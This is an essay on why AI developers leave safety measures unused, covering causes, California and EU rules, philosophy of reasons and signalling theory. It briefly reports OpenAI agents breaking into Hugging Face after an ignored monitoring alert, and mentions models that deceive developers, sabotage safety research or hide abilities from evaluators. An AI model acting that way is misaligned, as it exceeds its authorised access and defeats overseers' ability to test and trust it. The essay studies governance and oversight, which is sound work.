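# Why AI Developers Leave Safety Measures Unused: Inferring the Reasons from Statements, Behaviour and Leaks

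## The question and the possible causes

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have a growing number of safety measures available, but they use only some of them. These measures include tests for dangerous abilities, monitors that watch a model while it works, hidden marks that identify machine-made content, and access controls on the files that hold a model's learned parameters. When asked why they left a measure unused, companies usually give a reason, and regulators, journalists and researchers then have to decide how far to believe it. This is the stated reason. The operative reason is the one without which the company would probably have used the measure. The two may be the same, but an outsider usually cannot tell by looking.

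A dispute from early 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI released a programming model named GPT-5.3-Codex with a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In it, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for testing and guarding its models, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and pointed to the system card, where it had described the extra safeguards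 as necessary only in narrower circumstances.

If OpenAI is right about its own wording and the watchdog is right that the safeguards were missing, "not required" explains why the company broke no rule of its own, but not why the safeguards were off. Nothing in the framework forbade them, and a company that had them ready, trusted them and lost nothing by using them would presumably have switched them on anyway. Perhaps the engineers thought them useless or had not finished building them. Perhaps the safeguards would have delayed the launch while a competitor was about to release something similar, or perhaps nobody was responsible for them. An outsider cannot tell these explanations apart. The question came up again after the launch, when Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly set up safeguards of this kind for models it runs on a large scale inside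 the company.

### What counts as non-adoption

Non-adoption means that a developer does not use a safety measure that it knows of and that applies to its models. A company that has never heard of a technique has made no choice about it, so it has no motive to infer. A measure applies if it addresses a risk the model could pose, whether or not any document requires it. Otherwise a developer could avoid being counted as a non-adopter by narrowing its own documents. Under this definition, the missing safeguards at OpenAI count as non-adoption even if the company read its framework correctly.

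Partial use of a safety measure is often more informative than non-use, because any explanation for the gap must also fit the part that the developer does cover. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes how OpenAI labels the origin of AI-generated material with two systems, content credentials (a record of origin attached to a file) and a watermark named SynthID. The company has extended them to audio and says that text will follow as standards mature. Since OpenAI marks audio, it can hardly object to marking in general, so its reason for not yet covering text must concern text in particular.

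Delay means that the developer intends to use the measure but has not yet done so. The law sometimes allows this. Gao notes that companies whose systems were on the European market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The distinction between delay and non-adoption is not sharp, but repeatedly postponed deadlines are a reason to suspect non-adoption.

In a withdrawal, a developer drops a measure or takes back a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The old version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, explains that the new version does not include this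 commitment. Anthropic thus took back a promise but lowered none of its existing protections. Withdrawals are useful to investigators because they leave two dated decisions, and investigators can ask what changed between them.

### Six causes

Any of six causes can be enough to keep a measure out of use.

Doubt means the developer thinks the measure does not work. For example, a company might leave out a content filter because its own testers got around it in an afternoon.

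Incapacity means that the developer cannot put the safety measure in place in time. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic cites the report, and Blockchain.News quotes it.

Cost means that the developer is unwilling to accept the loss of money, speed or customers that would come from using the measure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave this kind of explanation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

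Rivalry means that the developer would use the measure if its rivals did too. Anthropic gave this reason for changing its policy, saying that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that holds back alone may fall behind.

Ideology is the cause when a developer rejects a safety measure on principle. For example, a developer that believes everyone should be free to run and alter AI models would refuse to build in a remote shutdown switch even if it cost nothing.

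Organisational failure means that nobody decided whether to use a safety measure, or that nobody carried out the decision to use it. For example, a safety team recommends a monitor and every manager agrees, but nobody is assigned to install it.

Cost and rivalry are easy to confuse, because competition is often what makes a measure expensive. They differ in what the developer would do if every competitor adopted the measure. A developer held back by rivalry would adopt it too, while one held back by cost would still decline, because the measure would slow its engineers or annoy its customers regardless of what others do.

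Several of these explanations can be offered for a single event. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesman that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That explanation is closer to incapacity. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the test could go on. This may have been a failure of organisation, with too large a decision left to whoever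 was on duty, or a considered judgment that turned out badly. The Attorney General and OpenAI also have an interest in the explanations they give, because blame helps the state's case and an industry-wide problem helps the company's defence.

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

| Cause | What would change the developer's conduct | What would probably fail |
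| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubt | Good evidence that the measure works | Appeals to responsibility |
| Incapacity | Time, research, outside help | A legal duty with an early deadline |
| Cost | A cheaper version, or a penalty larger than the saving | More evidence that the measure works |
| Rivalry | A rule or agreement that binds every competitor | Pressure on one company alone |
| Ideology | New leadership, or a legal duty | A cheaper version |
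| Organisational failure | A named person with the authority to act | More research on the measure |

A government that mistakes why developers leave a safety measure unused can spend years on the wrong policy. Evidence that the measure works can persuade a developer that doubts it, but won't help with one that fears its competitors, because that developer may already be convinced. A rule that applies to every developer addresses the fear of competitors, but if nobody can yet do what the rule demands, developers are likely to comply only on paper and request exemptions.

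### The developers and their rules

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of what outsiders know about their intentions comes from safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which model capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These commitments are usually conditional. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level in a field such as cybersecurity or biology must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development as well.

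METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a frontier safety policy. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. All twelve policies describe protections for released models, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like a pause. A developer can therefore leave a measure unused without breaking its commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues also point out that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against a competitor's claim that the measure is impractical.

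Many of these frameworks go back to voluntary commitments that the governments of Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, and four more joined later. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory must publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promise to explain publicly why their approach has changed whenever it does, but the commitments include no penalty for breaking these promises.

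California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned part of this into law. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from California's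 public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027.

SB 53 does not prescribe particular safeguards. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists both requirements among the provisions that the later law left out. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible, which is an objection from incapacity, and a barrier to open-source development, which is closer to ideology. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, too little to outweigh the cost of a very expensive measure. Stelling and colleagues note that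 it is also unclear what would count as a violation of a loosely worded framework.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in substance. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must take measures against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, including measurable risk tiers. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists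 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The Act's duties for these providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Each of these regimes makes developers put more on record, and the two laws also change the consequences of omitting a safety measure, but this may not change how developers behave.

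### How to weigh a piece of evidence

A single piece of evidence about motives seldom settles a case. The likelihood ratio measures how far it should shift one's opinion, and is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another.

Take a developer that has left a measure unused, and suppose that the cause is either doubt or cost, with even odds between them. The developer then publishes detailed tests in which the measure fails. Suppose that 60 in 100 developers moved by doubt would publish such tests, against 15 in 100 moved by cost, who have less reason to run them and may not like the results. The ratio is 60/15, or 4. The rule for updating is a multiplication:

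odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if doubt ÷ probability of the evidence if cost)

An observer who starts with even odds ends at 4 to 1 in favour of doubt, a probability of 80%. An observer who starts out thinking cost three times as likely as doubt ends at 4 to 3 in favour of doubt, or about 57%. They still disagree, but the tests have multiplied both observers' odds by four.

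Now suppose the developer publishes no tests, and a spokesman says instead that the company takes the matter seriously and is studying it. Perhaps 95 in 100 developers would say this if doubt were the cause, and 95 in 100 if it were cost. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. Even a sincere statement is no evidence about the cause if it is equally probable under every cause. Because only the ratio matters, a rare event with probabilities of 4% and 1% under the two causes carries as much weight as the published tests.

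These figures are invented. In real cases they are rough judgments, because nobody has a sample of a hundred developers to count. Each ratio also compares only two explanations. Published failures favour doubt over cost, but they may do little to distinguish doubt from incapacity, since a measure may fail today because the developer has not yet learned to build it. One can multiply ratios only when the items of evidence are independent, so three newspaper stories based on the same leaked memo count as one item.

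Five kinds of evidence are open to an outsider:

- Public statements, such as blog posts, system cards and spokesmen's replies, are plentiful, but the developer chooses the words.
- Conduct, meaning what a developer does and leaves undone, is harder to stage than a statement, though several causes can produce the same choice.
- Leaked and court-disclosed documents show what people inside a company wrote to one another, in a selection that somebody else made.
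- Employees speak through surveys, open letters and whistleblowing, and they know the company well without always having been present when it decided.
- Changes in law or competition alter one possible cause from outside, and observers can then see whether the developer's conduct changes with it.

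## What counts as a company's real reason

The word "reason" has at least three meanings, so people arguing about why a company left a safety measure unused may be talking about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that somebody acts on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why they acted, whether or not they thought about it.

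Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so no fact favours killing her, even if infidelity could favour a murder. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. The explanation is a fact about Othello, that he believes she betrayed him. The encyclopedia also gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but her own reason is that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks.

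AI developers can be in the minister's position. Suppose a developer leaves out a content filter and shows, correctly, that the filter blocks many harmless requests. That is a reason not to use the filter, but it may not have influenced anyone at the company. Critics who attack the test results and defenders who publish better ones are both arguing about whether the choice was justified, which doesn't settle why the managers made it.

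"Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay that Davidson reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), gives the classic account of what makes a reason the one a person actually acted on. For Davidson, a reason has two parts: a favourable attitude to actions of some kind, such as wanting them or thinking them a duty, and a belief that this action is of that kind. But a person can have both, do the action, and still have done it for some other reason. Davidson argues that "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight" differs from "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight" in that the first also means the reason caused the action.

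Many philosophers of the time rejected this. One objection was that causes work through laws, and no reliable law connects motives to actions, since people respond differently to the same threat. Davidson replied that he can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. If he is right, an investigator can work out why a company dropped a test without a general theory of how companies behave. Davidson also took reasons to be mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a minority view today, but the need for a "because" doesn't depend on that view.

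Davidson gives two further reasons to put less trust in explanations given afterwards. What people later present as the reason was often only one of many considerations at the time. People can also be wrong about their own motives, especially when they have two and like only one of them. In his example, a man who poisons Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive moved him. A developer's managers may likewise have thought a slow test unreliable and also wanted an early launch. They will probably cite the unreliability in their statement, and they may all believe it was their reason.

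### Whether a company can have a reason

Unlike Othello and the poisoner, a company contains many minds. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can itself be an agent, against the view that "the company's reason" is only shorthand for the reasons of the people in it. According to a review of their *Group Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and can act when the two don't match. A company with forecasts, targets and managers who act on both plausibly qualifies. List and Pettit hold that facts about the members fix every fact about the group, but the group's view on a question can still differ from what most of its members think.

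Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. Each will vote yes only if he or she thinks the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
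| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three vote against the measure, although a majority accepts each of the premises that would support it. If a chairperson held a vote on each premise and adopted the conclusion that followed, the measure would pass. An outsider who read the minutes would find a company that agrees the danger is serious, the protection works and the cost is bearable, but still rejects the measure. The company looks hypocritical even though everyone in the room has been sincere.

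Answering only one of the three objections would not change the result. If somebody convinces A that the protection works, A votes yes, but B and C still outvote A. The measure passes once somebody answers any two of the objections. Each employee therefore has a clear reason for voting no, but none of these reasons is the company's.

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty is general. Ideally, a method for combining members' judgments would meet four conditions:

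- It works for any set of views that the members might consistently hold.
- It always produces complete and consistent group views.
- It counts all members equally.
- It decides every proposition in the same way, from the members' views on that proposition alone.

No method can meet all four conditions, though any three are possible together. List and Pettit would give up the last, so that a group settles some propositions first and derives others from them. A company that works like this has reasons in a fairly strong sense, because it adopts or rejects a measure on grounds it has endorsed. Safety frameworks have this form, at least on paper, because the company first agrees which capabilities call for safeguards and then bases decisions about particular models on that agreement. In many other groups, as Pettit admits, people back the same decision for their own reasons, so the group has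 no shared reason for it.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that individuals still choose the group's procedure, so the group is less independent of them than it seems. This matters in practice because, in Pettit's example, whoever chooses between a vote on the premises and a vote on the conclusion also decides whether the company buys the protection.

### Three readings of one unused test

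In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) raises a similar problem about governments. He argues that most analysts explain an event such as the Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba as if one rational person had chosen it. He compares them to somebody who sees only the moves of a chess game on a screen and assumes that a single player is trying to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is playing, each moving its own pieces by routine, or that several players with different aims are bargaining over every move.

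These possibilities correspond to Allison's three models, and each explains the same unused safety test differently. Suppose a developer has a test for whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators, but releases a model without running the test.

An analyst who uses the rational model looks for a goal that would make skipping the test a reasonable choice. Allison illustrates this method with Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, two RAND specialists on the Soviet Union, who checked each possible Soviet objective against the details of what Moscow did. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because it was also installing longer-range missiles that were more expensive and easier to see. Similarly, an analyst could reject "the test cost too much" if the developer had run more expensive tests on the same model.

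The organisational model treats the release as the output of a routine. What an organisation does today probably follows procedures it already had, so the analyst asks for the release checklist. The staff may have written it for earlier models that were too weak to hide anything, and nobody has added the new test since, in which case nobody considered the test and rejected it.

Under the bargaining model, the release results from a contest among people with different aims and unequal power. In this example, safety researchers wanted to run the test and product managers wanted to keep the launch date. A senior executive kept the date and promised the researchers more staff the following year. None of them thought the test was worthless. To explain the release, the analyst needs to know who took part and what each person could offer in exchange.

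The models are mainly useful for deciding which documents to look for, and less useful for choosing between the answers. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of the book that Allison developed from this work, contends that the book does not explain the missile crisis and leaves some conceptual problems of the first edition unsolved. All three readings can be true of one event. For example, a checklist may lack a test because somebody bargained it away two years ago, and the managers may be content with the omission because it saves a week.

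### Removing one cause at a time

To find the operative reason, an investigator imagines removing one cause, leaving everything else unchanged, and asks whether the company would then probably have used the measure. Removing doubt means that the decision-makers are convinced the measure works. Removing rivalry means that every competitor uses it too, and removing organisational failure means that somebody has the job of deciding and the authority to act. A cause is operative only if removing it would have made use probable, for example by raising the chance from 5% to 70%. If the chance would have risen only to 15%, the cause contributed to the outcome but was not operative.

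This method suits regulators and campaigners, who mostly want to know what to change. It works poorly when two causes are each sufficient alone. Suppose the engineers think a monitor is useless and the finance director would refuse to pay for it anyway. If the engineers changed their minds, the finance director would still block the monitor, and if it became free, the engineers would still reject it. Removing either cause alone changes nothing, so the method suggests that the company had no reason for leaving the monitor unused.

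The solution is to remove causes in groups and look for the smallest group whose removal would probably have led the company to use the measure. Here that group is the monitor's cost and doubt about whether it works. A government that only pays for the monitor, or only funds a study showing that it works, will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the cause it addressed played no part.

In a harder version, the engineers reject the monitor in January because they doubt it, so the request never reaches the finance director, who would have refused it. The engineers' doubt caused the decision in Davidson's sense, but the monitor would have gone unused even without it. Investigators should report both facts, because a historian needs the cause of the decision and a regulator also needs to know that the finance director would have refused.

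A company's stated reason can be sincere and still be shaped by what its leaders want. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposes that people's wishes affect which memories, beliefs and ways of reasoning they use. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate, while those who want a particular conclusion favour the methods most likely to produce it, though they can reach it only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. An executive who wants an early launch may therefore remember a test's false alarms better than its successes, and sincerely conclude that the test doesn't work.

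Doubt about the test is the executive's motivating reason. But if the test had not threatened the launch, the executive would probably have judged it adequate and used it, which makes cost operative. Doubt may be operative too, because very strong evidence for the test could leave the executive with no reasonable-looking objection. With weaker evidence, the executive will probably just raise a new objection soon after somebody answers the first, though a sincere sceptic with several good objections would do the same for a while.

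When people in a company have different reasons for not using a safety measure, the company's real reason depends on who could block the measure. Suppose the researchers doubt a test, the executives fear that a competitor will launch first, and the investors want revenue sooner. If the executives alone decide, the researchers' doubts matter only as far as they influence the executives. If each group has a veto, the company will use the test only when all three objections are gone. An investigator who knows everyone's motives but not how the company decides can't tell which motives kept the test from being used.

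Sometimes a company drops a measure because nobody was responsible for it. Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions, but nobody intended this omission, so there is no motivating reason. Organisational failure is still operative as an explanation, because the company would probably have used the measure if somebody had been responsible for it. The investigator should then ask why nobody was. If managers left the post empty for two years to save a salary, cost explains the organisational failure.

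### How words and deeds come apart

A company may promise a safety measure and then not use it, without anyone having lied. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar failure at NASA, which launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan's book rejects the view that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* attributes that view to the official commission and the press.

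The danger came from the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers repeatedly patched the problem with heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold, but they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

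Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps information from the people who need it. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) describes knowledge scattered among separate units, a problem made worse by a habit of secrecy inside each one. Something similar could happen at an AI developer. The policy team publishes a sincere promise to run a test before every release, but the release team works from a different list, and the engineers who know that the test is broken report to neither team.

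Schedule pressure is still part of Vaughan's explanation. SuperSummary quotes her view that managers and engineers alike saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as "normal and non-deviant". The effect of removing schedule pressure therefore depends on when we imagine removing it. Managers who already thought the risk acceptable might have launched anyway if the pressure had been absent only on the last evening, but they might never have come to accept the risk if it had been absent in the preceding years.

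Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. To keep that legitimacy, organisations loosen the connection between these structures and their daily work, which is called decoupling. An AI developer might set up a safety board because regulators and customers expect one, but still decide about releases in the product meeting. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson adds that an organisation facing conflicting demands can satisfy some people with talk and others with action. The talk can then make it easier to do the opposite.

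In decoupling, the gap between promise and practice is useful to the company, whether or not anybody planned it, while in structural secrecy it may be useful to nobody. How senior managers respond when they learn about the gap should help show which of the two is responsible. They will probably try to close it if the cause was structural secrecy, but if the company was decoupling, they are more likely to revise the wording or do nothing until outsiders notice. Neither theory adds a seventh cause to the list. Structural secrecy is one form of organisational failure, and decoupling often conceals cost or rivalry, because the company finds the measure too expensive to carry out and the promise too valuable to drop.

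### When one cause dominates

A cause dominates if removing it alone would probably have led the company to use the measure, and removing any other single cause would not. With doubt and cost as the two candidates, the main patterns are these:

| Remove doubt alone | Remove cost alone | Remove both | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not used | Used | Used | Cost dominates |
| Used | Not used | Used | Doubt dominates |
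| Used | Used | Used | Both are operative and neither dominates |
| Not used | Not used | Used | Only the pair is operative |
| Not used | Not used | Not used | Some other cause also blocks the measure |

In the third pattern, the company would pay for the measure if it trusted it, and would try it despite its doubts if it were free. Even somebody who had read every email in the company could not say whether cost or doubt was the dominant cause, because the company leaves the measure unused only when both are present. A regulator can still ask whether the cost or the doubt would be easier to change.

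The question can also have no answer because the company had not decided how it would act in other circumstances. If the managers never discussed a measure, there may be no fact about what they would have done had it been cheaper. More often, an answer exists but outsiders lack the evidence to find it. Narrow questions are more likely to have an answer. "Why does OpenAI neglect safety?" covers hundreds of decisions by different people, whereas "Why did OpenAI apparently release GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against deception?" concerns one launch of one model, and a few people probably know what would have changed that decision.

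## What a developer's stated reasons are worth

The simplest way to find out why a developer left out a safety measure is to ask, and most developers will answer. The answer's value as evidence depends on whether the developer would have said something else if its reason had been different.

### When every developer says the same thing

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker can convey through cheap talk, meaning statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both.

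Suppose 100 developers have left out the same monitor. Fifty doubt that it works, 30 want to save money, and the other 20 never made a decision about it. A regulator would fund a study for the doubters and leave them alone for a year, fine those saving money, and order the other 20 to reform their management. All 100 would prefer the study, so they all have a reason to say they doubt that the monitor works.

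If the regulator believed whatever it heard, the 50 developers without doubts would gain by claiming to have them. So all 100 say that they are not yet convinced the monitor works. The regulator already knew that half of the developers were doubters, and it learns nothing more from 100 identical statements. No developer has a reason to say anything different, since one that admits to saving money gets a fine. The honest doubters can't distinguish themselves by what they say, because the others can copy it.

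Crawford and Sobel showed that talk can convey more when the speaker and the listener want similar things. In a version of their standard example, a developer needs between zero and one year to install a measure. Every length is equally likely, and only the developer knows the true one. The regulator wants to grant exactly the time needed, while the developer wants that time plus a small extra amount, *b*.

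Exact answers fail, because every developer would add something to the true figure. Vague answers can work. Let *b* be 0.1 of a year, about five weeks. Developers that need less than 0.3 of a year say "soon", the rest say "not soon", and the regulator grants each group its average, 0.15 or 0.65 of a year. A developer that needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both grants, so it doesn't mind which it gets. Developers that need less prefer the short grant and those that need more prefer the long one, so nobody gains by giving the wrong answer. The border between the two answers lies at:

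border = 1/2 − 2*b*

The border falls to 0.1 when *b* is 0.2 and reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. When *b* is 0.25 or higher, the developer's statements carry no information.

A developer's request for government help in protecting its model files is among the more informative statements, because help with the wrong problem is of no use to the developer. Explaining to a regulator why it skipped a test is probably among the less informative, as is blaming the competition. Semafor reported in early 2026 that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators. A chief executive with no wish to slow down would say the same thing as one who would gladly slow down if others did.

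### Motives that people don't know and motives that audiences accept

Crawford and Sobel assume the speaker knows the truth. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), collected evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one study, people compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

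Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that people often explain themselves by applying shared beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour. If so, an executive who says that a test produced too many false alarms may be giving an explanation that any informed person would find plausible.

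Their finding applies only partly to companies. Choosing stockings takes seconds and leaves no record, whereas a release decision can take weeks of meetings and memos. An executive who misjudges her own motive can still remember who proposed dropping a safety test and how the others replied. Interviewers will therefore probably learn more by asking executives what happened than by asking them why they did it.

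In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as the words people use to answer questions about their conduct. He held that each setting has its own stock of answers that satisfy the people asking. He added that people consider in advance which justifications others will accept, and that this can affect what they do. A company that cannot find an acceptable reason for dropping a safety measure may therefore keep it.

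On this view, a stated reason is better evidence of what the audience accepts than of the speaker's motives. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Such a shift makes "our rivals won't wait" easier to say in public, so more companies will probably say it even if their motives stay the same.

Companies usually have several audiences. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) studied the European Commission's consultation on its AI law, in which 348 participants wrote a free text and answered survey questions about their concern for safety, rights and explainability. A language model scored how strongly each text expressed these concerns. On safety, the correlation between the text scores and the survey answers was 0.029, so the scores were almost no help in predicting the answers.

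Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in their survey answers, by an average of 1.00 on a standardised scale, while public authorities expressed less, by an average of 0.70. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that regulators, competitors, customers and investors all read such texts, and that a business may stress the risks of AI to look like a responsible leader. They give the example of Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe and presents its own framework as a model for others.

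This suggests that organisations fit their public positions to their readers, though the two researchers decline to infer strategic intent from it. The model scored whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how worried participants were. That mismatch applied to every group, so it can't easily explain why business associations and public authorities moved in opposite directions. The groups were also small, with 38 associations and 15 authorities.

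### What makes a statement informative

A statement is most obviously informative when it hurts the speaker. OpenAI's concession that its framework was ambiguously worded deserves more belief than its claim that the watchdog had misread it, because a company whose wording was clear would be unlikely to volunteer that it was ambiguous. Investigators should still ask how the admission helps the company, since a small confession can make a larger claim more believable.

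Listeners can also check some statements. Anyone with access to a filter can measure whether it "blocks 8% of harmless requests", but outsiders can't inspect the state of mind described by "Our engineers weren't convinced". The possibility of a check discourages false claims even if nobody takes the measurement, as long as the developer expects that somebody might and that a false figure would harm it. An oath works in a similar way, by adding the risk of prosecution for perjury.

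Costly signals are harder to judge. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) contains the basic idea, that an expensive act is informative if it is more expensive for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. Suppose a developer claims to doubt a monitor and offers to let an outside laboratory test it and to install it if it passes. Being believed is worth $50 million to the developer. For a sincere doubter, who expects the monitor to fail, the offer costs $10 million. For a developer that is only saving money and knows that the monitor works, it costs $80 million, because it will have to install it. Only the doubter makes the offer. The condition is:

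cost to the sincere < value of being believed < cost to the insincere

If the monitor were cheap to install and the offer cost the insincere developer only $30 million, both developers would make the offer. The regulator would then learn nothing from it, even though both had paid.

Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 shows how hard this condition is to apply. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also accepted "costly delays" to releases and to its own internal use of models. But Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan,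 2026) reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

If delays reliably raised a company's share price, a company that cared nothing for safety would announce them too. But Amodei couldn't have been sure beforehand that the price would rise, and it may have risen for other reasons. Anthropic also lost weeks to the delay, and Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The transfers are probably the better signal, because they reduce what the company can build for as long as they last.

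Finally, some statements are specific enough to be proved wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match the combined findings of participants in its public reward programme, and of comparing the two sets of findings in a report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. This proves only so much, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, but it could have missed the deadline. By contrast, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has no date or test, and outsiders cannot know when the condition applies.

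### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's replacement of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 is a good case because several people at the company explained the decision differently. The safety measure here is the commitment to pause when the required protections are not ready.

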